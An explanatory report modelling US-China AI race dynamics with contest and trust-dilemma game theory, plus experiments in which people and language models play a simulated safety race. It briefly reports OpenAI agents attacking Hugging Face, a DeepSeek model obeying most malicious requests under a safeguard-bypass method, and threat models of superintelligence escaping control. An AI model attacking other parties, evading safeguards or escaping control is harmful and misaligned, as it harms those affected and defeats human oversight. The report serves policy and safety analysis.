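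Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States put speed ahead of safety partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the danger Compton had weighed. Calculations showed this was improbable, but Teller and some colleagues were still worried when the first test went ahead in 1945.

Germany was not close to building a bomb. Its army concluded in 1942 that one wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists spent the remaining years on a small reactor project. Allied investigators learned this from captured papers only in late 1944. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing to support building one if he had known the Germans would fail.

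Better information also came too late to change much. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. By then the project had money, staff and its own goals.

This was an extreme case, since the countries were at war and few Americans could have accepted a German victory. The United States can learn far more about Chinese AI today, because Chinese companies sell their models abroad and publish much of their research. It is harder to learn about unreleased systems, or about what leaders would do if they thought AGI was near.

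### Going first to keep others from doing so

A country may want to be first because it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. This adds what might be called a saviour premium to the value of winning. Suppose a country thinks its own AI would be safe with probability s1 and its rival's with probability s2. With an enmity of e, winning is worth s1 to it and losing is worth s2(1 − e). If it thought its rival just as safe as itself, the gap between winning and losing would be s1 × e. Distrust adds

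(s1 − s2)(1 − e)

to that gap (derived here).

For a country with an enmity of 0.4 that expects both AIs to be safe 90 percent of the time, the gap is 0.36. If it gives its rival's AI only a 60 percent chance of being safe, the gap rises to 0.54. With the same estimates and no enmity, the gap is still 0.3. Two countries that shared every goal would still race if each trusted its own engineers this much more than the other's, though they couldn't both be right. The same distrust could draw a country that wants only diffusion to the frontier.

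Anthropic gives some reasons for distrust. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations. In an American government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These results concern misuse, however, and don't show which country would be better at controlling a very powerful system.

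The American record on control gives less reason for confidence. Amodei wrote the September essay partly because OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Parrack notes that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. The newsletter post *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of unquestioning faith in its own view of the contest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells frontier models.

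A country can also easily lose the premium by racing. If hurrying cut its own chance of success from 90 to 60 percent, its AI would be no safer than the rival's, and it would have no extra reason to go first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A country can hold to all of this only while its lead is large enough for it to be careful.

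### What would make different goals dependable

Supporters of the hopeful view can reply that different goals still help if the link between the prizes is weak. If a tenth of the diffusion prize is tied to the frontier, two-thirds of the reduction in frontier effort remains. A company or country that took a clear lead in capability but gained little use or revenue over the following year would be evidence of a weak link. Asia Society reports that in 2025 the favourite model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed almost every month. Such frequent changes are not evidence of a weak link, because they could mean that a lead wins users only while it lasts.

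A leader could weaken the link on purpose by sharing what it gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that promising to share enough of the prize removes the reason to deploy first. Aschenbrenner would offer China part of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, but only once America was clearly going to win, when much of the race would already be over.

Credible signals could also restore the benefit, but they have to be much more burdensome for a country that wants the frontier than for one that doesn't. In the lottery contest, a keen country gains 0.29 if its equally keen rival wrongly thinks it values the frontier at 5. A country that does value the frontier at 5 gains only about 0.13 from correcting a rival's belief that its valuation is 10 (derived here). Spending money wouldn't separate the two, because the keen country would pay more to send the signal.

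A country's heavy spending on AI adoption is weak evidence that it isn't racing for the frontier, because it could later use the same chips for frontier research. Immediately giving away its best model would be stronger evidence, because that gives up the advantage a frontier racer wants. If Anthropic is right that Chinese companies are keeping their best models closed, this evidence is weakening.

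A verified limit on the computing power used to develop new systems would be stronger still. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment lists how computing power is divided as one possible standard for a slower pace. Evaluators with the kind of access Amodei proposes could check such a limit inside a company, but Singer cautions that the science of verification is at an early stage. The hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has agreed on with China would reveal accidents, but not how much either side was investing in frontier AI.

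In an all-pay auction, the less keen country gains nothing by proving its lack of interest, because it expects to break even either way. Its keener rival gains 5 from learning the truth, so the rival would have to offer something in return for inspections, such as access to chips or technology.

Parrack proposes that the United States rely less on China's goals. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates could make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the American laboratory used all of a six-month lead for safety work, it could rebuild that lead in under seven months (this report's calculation). This works only if American laboratories can protect their models and research, since a rival that stole them could close much of the gap almost immediately.

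## The view that both sides misjudge what winning is worth

Some critics of the race think governments and companies overestimate the benefits of coming first and ignore much of the harm a disaster would do to them. If these critics are right, two countries with the same goal could still stop racing once both had worked out what achieving it was worth.

### Running fast without being in a race

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates what people are doing from what would serve their interests. Chess champions could play their best chess at a tournament that gives prizes only for checkers, but that would be a mistake. Similarly, several companies might build AI as fast as they can even though speed isn't the best choice for any of them. Grace compares them to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether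 it holds treasure or soldiers.

People use the race to justify putting others at risk, and to explain why they don't try to negotiate. Grace points out that both arguments work only if speed is in the racers' interest. If the racers are wrong about this, someone might be able to persuade them to slow down.

The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that AI competition has no finish line and that a lead brings small, temporary rewards because knowledge spreads easily. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model. But the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also argue that a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival or disabling its research.

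They accept that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. AI depends on the same advanced chips, so an American lead might last longer than the quick spread of ideas suggests.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) focuses on the risks of racing. A country may lose the race or provoke a war, and if it wins, it may lose control of the AI it has built. Rendall and colleagues also warn against provoking China, which doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

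### Does coming first bring dominance?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether having the best AI would let a country dominate everyone else. Suppose AI progresses through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. A country falling behind could also steal the leader's models or attack its data centres. Rapid self-improvement might turn a small lead into a large one, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would dominate.

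They show how their arguments change the game by adjusting one country's payoffs in steps. The other country's payoffs are the same.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

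The first two rows are both prisoner's dilemmas. Making a mutual race more dangerous doesn't help by itself, because a country still gets 4 by racing alone and only 3 by holding back with its rival. In the third row, a country no longer does better by racing alone, and in the last row it clearly does worse. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. The second row arguably overstates the value of racing alone, since a country that did so would face some of the added danger too.

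In every row, a country still does better to race if its rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race whatever happens, and they think such certainty is unrealistic.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want to race. They suppose that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to protect their own survival.

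On those assumptions, a rival with nuclear weapons would see the project as a threat to its ability to retaliate, and might attack before the project was finished. A rival that didn't understand what superintelligence could do would have no reason to attack, but it wouldn't be racing either. A rival that expected to win might also wait, but the race would then be too close for either side to spare time for safety. A system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overrule their own country's institutions.

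Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, the kind of coordination game described earlier. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

How much trust the countries need depends on the payoffs (calculated for this report). Let t be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10t on average, and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t). Holding back is better if t is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, which supports the claim that inspections could be enough even if they are far from perfect. But in the earlier coordination game, where danger lowers each country's payoff by 4, holding back is worth 7t and racing is worth 6t + 3(1 − t), so each country has to be at least 75 percent sure that the other will hold back.

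Inspectors would also need to be able to tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be easy, because such a project would need enormous data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. Their argument is less convincing when the companies that sell AI to the public are also building the most advanced systems, often on the same kinds of chips.

Abraham and colleagues compare the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game with other possibilities. One is chicken, in which each country wants to do the opposite of what its rival does. They consider this unrealistic in their own model, where the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. It can arise if a second racer adds enough danger (derived here). In the earlier example with a cost of 2, suppose that each country loses a further 4 if both accelerate:

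| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 7, 7 | 2, 8 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country wants to race if its rival holds back, but not if its rival has already started racing. Trust doesn't solve this problem, because a country that was sure of its rival's restraint would race.

They also study a version in which the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI, and both earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the original example, accelerating against a cautious rival is worth a net 1 in the round when AGI arrives. With a 10 percent chance of AGI each round, restraint can last if a cautious country earns at least 0.11 more per round from ordinary AI than it would by accelerating. With a 50 percent chance, it must earn at least 1 more (both thresholds are this report's calculations). Believing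 that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder. Faster development adds to the temptation to accelerate if it also brings in more money before AGI, as it may for companies selling the strongest models.

### When a leader and a laggard would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. In its model, a leader and a laggard each choose whether to race or to pause and make the technology as safe as possible. The winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system if it raced, and no chance if it paused. The paper bases the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

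The states' choices depend on four quantities. The capability gap is the size of the leader's lead. The winner's advantage, a, is how much better a safe win is than a safe loss. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − a, so a works like enmity on the earlier scale. A disaster is worth −C to both states, where C is the cost of losing control and can be much greater than the value of winning. Technological uncertainty determines how often the trailing state wins anyway.

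Racing against a state that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by some number k. When uncertainty is 0.1, k is about 4.5. Let q be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. With their formulas slightly rearranged, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C + 1 ≥ (a/0.15) × q × (1 − 1/k),

and pauses even though its rival is racing if

C + 1 ≥ (0.85a/0.15) × q × (k − 1).

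The left side is how much worse off a disaster leaves a state that would otherwise have won safely. The right side is larger when winning matters more or when the state is more likely to lose if it doesn't race.

Suppose that the two states are level, a is 1 and C is 3 (an example calculated for this report). If both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time, but the risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff to 0.33, so it prefers to pause. If its rival races, it expects −0.03 from racing and −0.19 from pausing, so it races. This is a trust problem, because each state does best by matching its rival's choice. The next table, also calculated from the same formulas, shows the results for other values of C and for larger leads.

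| Leader's lead | Both race | Trust problem | Laggard alone races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A higher cost of losing control always moves the states towards a pause, but a larger lead has mixed effects. If C is 2, two states that are level have a trust problem. A lead of 0.1 makes both race, because the laggard has more to gain by racing and the leader is not far enough ahead to feel safe. With a lead of 0.2, the leader is safe enough to pause and the laggard races alone. The chance of disaster is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race, because the laggard usually loses.

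A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. When two states are level, lowering a from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which both are sure to pause from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling uncertainty to 0.2 reduces that cost to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But one state always wins in their equations, so what they call uncertainty has the same effect as low decisiveness.

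For the same reason, one of the states still builds superintelligence under a mutual pause in the model, but it does so safely, so the pause isn't quite a moratorium. The results therefore describe when states would take every precaution, which is easier for them to accept than giving up the technology.

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same winner's advantage and the same cost of disaster. But each state's choice depends only on its own values and on what its rival does, so the formulas also cover states with different goals (derived here). Suppose the states are level, C is 1.2 and a is 1 for both, so both race. If one state's winner's advantage falls to 0.5, that state would pause if its rival did. But its rival races regardless, so both keep racing and the risk stays at 15 percent.

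### What each side has to lose

One side's change of mind has no effect in that example partly because each state can only race or pause. Another model, derived here, lets both sides choose any speed and add to a shared hazard. The closest published model is Gan's. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) combines a lottery contest with a separate loss from disaster for each player, but its players also bear the expense of their spending on performance and safety. In the model derived here, speed has no drawback except the danger it creates.

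Measure each side's speed by the hazard it adds, y1 or y2, and call the total Y. The chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−Y), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The prize goes to one side by lottery, so side 1's chance of winning, p1, is y1/Y. Side 1 values the prize at V1 and what it already has at W1, and a disaster destroys both. Its expected payoff is

e^(−Y) × (V1p1 + W1).

Only the ratio of what it has to what it could win affects its choice. Call this ratio w1 = W1/V1, and divide the payoff by V1 to get

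e^(−Y) × (p1 + w1).

If side 1 goes slightly faster, its chance of winning rises at a rate of p2/Y. But the added hazard puts at risk everything it expects to have, which is p1 + w1. It stops speeding up when the two are equal:

p2/Y = p1 + w1.

Side 2 stops when p1/Y = p2 + w2. Adding the two conditions, and using the fact that the chances of winning add up to 1, gives

1/Y = 1 + w1 + w2, so Y = 1/(1 + w1 + w2).

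Putting this back into the first condition shows that side 1 wins with probability (1 + w2)/(2 + w1 + w2). The table gives some results.

| w1 and w2 | Side 1's speed | Side 2's speed | Total hazard | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 72% |
| 0 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 72% |
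| 4 and 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 89% |

If both sides think they have only the prize to lose, they have a 37 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If side 2 comes to value what it already has as much as the prize, the chance rises to 61 percent. Side 1 slows down too, although its values haven't changed. Side 2's caution makes side 1 more likely to win, so side 1 now has more to lose from a disaster.

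Only the sum of w1 and w2 affects the total hazard, so a race between sides with ratios of 2 and 0 is as safe as a race between two sides with ratios of 1. Each side adds its own hazard, so restraint by either one helps. In Polborn's model, by contrast, only the more eager side determines the danger.

The ratio rises if a side has more to lose or if the prize is smaller. Convincing a side that a disaster would be worse therefore has the same effect as convincing it that first place is worth less. If two sides, each with a ratio of 1, both decided the prize was worth half as much, their ratios would rise to 2 and their chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 72 to 82 percent.

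But the gains get smaller as the sides become more cautious. For a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the two ratios have to add up to about 8.5, so each side would have to value what it has more than four times as highly as the prize. If both sides instead agreed to cut their speed by 99 percent, almost all the danger would disappear and each would keep the same chance of winning.

The formula also assumes that both sides know how dangerous speed is. If they underestimate the danger, they could value the prize correctly and still race too fast. For example, if each has a ratio of 1 but thinks speed is half as dangerous as it is, they choose twice as much hazard, and their chance of avoiding disaster falls from 72 to 51 percent. The formula leaves out the benefits of speed other than winning, and the possibility that delay prolongs existing dangers.

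### Leaders who think the prize is worth it

People in power may, however, believe that winning is worth a great deal. Arbel and Tokson quote the White House's AI Action Plan, which says the United States is racing for "global dominance". Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's summary, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

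Statements like these challenge the trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, so a state gains little by breaking an agreement that keeps it safe. A government that wants dominance for its own sake might still break the agreement. If that government doesn't doubt that its lead would last, other people's doubts won't restrain it.

The size of the prize also matters in the model from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The 10 percent threshold mentioned earlier applies when a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the risk has to reach 50 percent before a mutual pause is stable. One commenter on the post suggests that the prize could look enormous to an individual leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing.

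Fear of losing doesn't change that threshold, but it raises the amount of trust a pause requires (derived here). Suppose winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9 and the risk is 20 percent. If losing is worth −1, each side has to be at least 44 percent sure the other will pause. If losing is worth −9, the same as a disaster, each has to be at least 80 percent sure.

Katzke and Futerman themselves treat domination by a rival and loss of control of AI as equally bad for a state. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Since it regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, it goes ahead. It would hold back only if an agreement brought the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10 percent.

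In the formula derived above, each side's ratio is what it has to lose (the difference in value between a safe defeat and a disaster) divided by the prize (the difference between victory and a safe defeat). A government that values victory at 10 and both defeat and disaster at −10 has a ratio of 0. However terrible it thinks a disaster would be, it races as if it had nothing to lose, because it considers defeat just as bad. If it came to value disaster at −50, its ratio would be 2. Against a rival with a ratio of 0, this change would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 37 to 72 percent.

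Roussel and colleagues think that leaders are becoming more worried about losing control. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the safety institutes that several governments then set up, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it soon after taking office. The declarations and polls show concern about disaster, but not how many leaders would accept a rival's victory to avoid one.

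## Does a keener rival make the other side speed up or give up?

When one country becomes keener to win, its rival eases off slightly in the lottery contest model but speeds up in the research race model. Experiments have tested parts of both predictions. In simple contests for money, people at a disadvantage usually spend a little less, but their stronger opponents barely cut their spending. In a game designed to resemble an AI race, people tended to take more risks after their opponent had done so.

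### Contests between unequal players

In *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016), 192 people in Munich competed in pairs by buying lottery tickets. In even contests, both players got one ticket for each point they spent. In uneven contests, one player got two per point. The prize was 200 points (€2) in 20 rounds and 1,000 points (€10) in another 10.

Cheaper effort should work like a larger prize, so the weaker player in effect faces a rival that is twice as keen. The table compares average spending in the later rounds with the prediction, calculated here from the paper's formula.

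| | Prize of 200: predicted | Prize of 200: actual | Prize of 1,000: predicted | Prize of 1,000: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even contest | 50 | 60 | 250 | 260 |
| Weaker player | 44 | 54 | 222 | 191 |
| Stronger player | 44 | 59 | 222 | 259 |

In even contests, people spent 21 percent more than predicted for the small prize and 4 percent more for the large one. Against a stronger opponent, weaker players cut their spending by 10 percent for the small prize and 27 percent for the large one, compared with a predicted 11 percent for both. The 10 percent cut was statistically significant only after March and Sahm allowed for players' personal characteristics. The stronger players cut their spending by less than 3 percent, although they were predicted to cut back just as much as the weaker players.

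The contest as a whole became more intense despite the discouragement. Because the stronger players got two tickets per point, the two sides together bought 36 percent more tickets for the large prize than in an even contest, close to the predicted 33 percent (calculated here). The same figures imply that total effort would fall by about 32 percent if one side instead became half as keen. That supports the hopeful view, although nearly all the reduction would come from that side.

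March and Sahm suggest that favourites keep spending because they expect to win and would be especially disappointed to lose. If governments feel the same way, a leading country might not slow down much after its rival lost interest.

Experience may also matter. For the large prize, the weaker players' average spending rose from 155 points in the first three rounds to 230 in the last three. But players switched roles halfway through, and those in the weaker role at the end had made riskier choices in an earlier task, so the increase might reflect their greater willingness to gamble rather than experience.

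Citing a 2015 survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, March and Sahm call the experimental evidence mixed. They report that Rockenbach and Waligora also found discouragement only among weaker players when one side had a twofold advantage, but on both sides when the advantage was fourfold. Fonseca found it on both sides at a ratio of 7 to 3, for a prize of only 20 pence. An earlier review by Sheremeta (2018), which has the same title as the one by Chowdhury and colleagues, concludes that people commonly spend significantly more than theory predicts, but that experiments generally support the discouragement effect.

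*Inequality and Competitive Effort*, by Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues, compared contests in which players had unequal resources, abilities or possible outcomes. Total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, because the disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively. The analysis suggests that people care less about money when the rules of a contest favour one side. American export controls put China at this kind of disadvantage by contributing to its shortage of chips.

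Experiments with unequal prizes more closely resemble a race between countries with different goals. In one pair of experiments, the same people played even and uneven contests. They invested less when their resources were unequal, but unequal prizes made no difference. In another experiment, one player moved first and on average invested half of what the prize was worth to them. The second player often either dropped out or invested at least as much as the first, but only slightly more, whatever the prize was worth to the second player. A keener first mover might therefore make some rivals give up and others try to match it.

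### A model of copying and cutting corners

Players in these contests spend money to win but don't choose how much danger to accept. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds that choice. In the model, developers race over many rounds, earning a little in each and a large prize for finishing first. In every round, a developer can play safe, which costs money, or unsafe, which costs nothing and lets it advance s times as fast. A developer that plays unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The chance is p if it never plays safe, and falls in proportion to how often it does.

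Developers tend to copy others who earn more, rather than calculate their best strategy, and occasionally try something else at random. Successful strategies therefore spread as they would in biological evolution. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

The main results for a short race follow from the prize alone. Take the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs as the unit of payoff. Two safe developers share the prize and earn 1/2 each per round. An unsafe developer finishes sooner, so it earns s(1 − p) per round against a safe rival, which gets nothing. Two unsafe developers earn s(1 − p)/2 each. Both do better if both are safe when

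1/2 > s(1 − p)/2, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/s.

But safe play has to do better than unsafe play in a population split evenly between the two before it tends to take over. This requires

1/2 + 0 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though every developer would be better off if all were safe. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed only in this middle range, because developers gain from taking risks below it and learn to be safe without being forced above it. In a very long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and safe strategies can succeed at lower levels of risk.

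*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to developers with different numbers of competitors. Unsafe play becomes much less common when a few developers compete with very many others. But all of them still want the same prize, so we can learn little from this result about differences in goals.

### People in an AI race

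*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, turned the model into a game for pairs of people recruited online. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. Each person played as a company in a race of at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A safe move advanced a company by one step, and an unsafe move advanced it by one and a half.

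If both companies played safe, each earned 1 point in that round. If both were unsafe, each earned 2. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but it might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of its moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table uses the paper's formulas to show a player's expected payoff if neither side ever changed its move.

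| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

With a maximum risk of 60 percent, this is a coordination game, because each player does best by matching its rival. But players can change their moves, and a single unsafe move, which would carry a risk of only about 7 percent in a nine-round race, is enough to beat someone who always plays safe. Many people in the experiment started with an unsafe move and then responded to their opponent's moves, so Fernández Domingos and Han added to the model a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. When developers reliably copy whatever earns more, the model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, and almost entirely safe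 play at 90 percent.

People's behaviour changed much less. From the second round on, they chose unsafe moves 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at the two higher risk levels. The model matches these figures better if its players behave much more randomly.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance. People would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their choices in a separate gambling task would predict how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent version later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, they found no significant difference between the versions.

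They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe move more than doubled, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent (this report's conversion). This looks more like the research race than like discouragement. However, some pairs may have been more reckless than others. In an analysis that allows for this, the link for players who had just played safe themselves is less than half as strong and just misses statistical significance.

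The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one step further ahead was associated with a drop in the chance of an unsafe move from, say, 50 percent to about 43 percent, but this effect was barely significant. After a player's own unsafe move, players who were further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers caution that these patterns don't show what caused each move.

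The game is also limited as a test of discouragement. In an ordinary contest, a player who gives up saves money. In this game, an unsafe move always earns more in the current round, and only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who no longer hoped to win would have no reason to play safe. People who took risks when they were behind might have been trying to catch up, or might have given up on the prize and taken the extra points.

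### Language models in the same race

Researchers could run many more variations if AI systems were good stand-ins for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5 nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while people averaged 56 percent. The next table gives the share of unsafe moves, in percent, for people and five of the models.

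| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

The Gemini models responded to the level of risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded even more strongly, making nearly every move unsafe at the lowest risk and nearly every move safe at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano came close to the human averages, but the opponent's last move was among the weakest predictors of its next move, whereas for people it was by far the best. Claude Sonnet 5 relied on the opponent's last move about as much as people did, but was unsafe only 22 percent of the time.

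People also varied more than Claude Opus 5 did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns of play and found that people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two across all its races, and both began with two safe moves.

The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model that it was running a company with a very daring executive, rather than a very cautious one, raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. The results of a simulated race between "China" and "America" could therefore mostly reflect how the experimenter described the two countries.

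It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. They didn't give the seven other models this test.

In races with three, four and five players, unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of competitors. GPT-5 nano's share of unsafe moves rose from 16 to 27 percent, then fell to 22, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed between 83 and 87 percent. Across these races, GPT-5 nano was unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. GPT-5.4 nano's position made almost no difference to how often it was unsafe.

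### An experiment with separate prizes

In all the AI race games, both sides want the same prize, so none of them directly tests how a player responds to a keener rival. The risk in the games falls only on the player who takes it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. A £2 prize matters far less than national survival, and people playing for themselves may behave differently from governments.

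A better experiment would set each player's prize separately, at random, and tell both players the amounts. The most useful comparison would keep one player's prize at 100 and change only the rival's. The table shows predictions, derived here from the earlier models, of how the first player's average effort would change from its level when both prizes are 100.

| Rival's prize | Lottery contest | All-pay auction | Research race |
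|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% lower | 50% lower | 15% lower |
| 200 | 11% lower | 50% lower | 13% higher |

All three models predict that a player will relax when its rival is less keen. They disagree only about how a player responds to a keener rival, so an experiment that made one side less keen could not distinguish between them.

Players would need to choose how fast to go and pay more for going faster, so that giving up would save them money. In one version, they would pay for all their effort at the start. In another, they would keep paying until somebody won. Comparing the two would show whether the timing of costs determines how people respond to a keener rival, as the models imply.

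Some groups should also face a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings and becomes more likely as either speeds up. Giving some players a head start would then test whether a keen laggard is more dangerous than a keen leader. The experimenters could also sometimes have a computer choose the rival's moves at random, and tell the players that this might happen, to find out whether a rival's speed causes people to hurry.

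Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. People's spending varied so much in March and Sahm's even contests for €10 that, by this report's estimate, a test with one choice per person would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 11 percent drop. Repeated choices would reduce that number. Larger prizes would help show whether people respond the same way when more is at stake, and having teams make some of the decisions would be a little closer to how governments choose.

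## Does the danger come from building stronger systems or from spreading them?

A difference in goals changes how much effort each side puts into developing frontier AI. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on whose effort creates the danger and how much of the danger comes from AI that people already use.

### Whose speed matters

Suppose two countries in a lottery contest value the frontier at 15 and 5 instead of 10 and 10. Their total effort falls from 5 to 3.75, but the country with the higher valuation raises its effort from 2.5 to 2.81. That country wins 75 percent of the time, and its rival, whose effort is 0.94, wins the rest. The winner's expected effort therefore falls slightly, from 2.5 to 2.34. The table adds two other pairs of valuations (derived here).

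| Valuations | Total effort | Faster side's effort | Winner's expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 15 and 5 | 3.75 | 2.81 | 2.34 |
| 10 and 5 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 1.85 |
| 20 and 10 | 6.67 | 4.44 | 3.70 |

Total effort is the right measure of the danger if any project could cause a disaster, as in Gan's model, where a catastrophe at one lab destroys what every lab has. The faster side's effort matters more if the danger comes from the most advanced system, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner finishes its AI, so only the winner's haste can cause a disaster.

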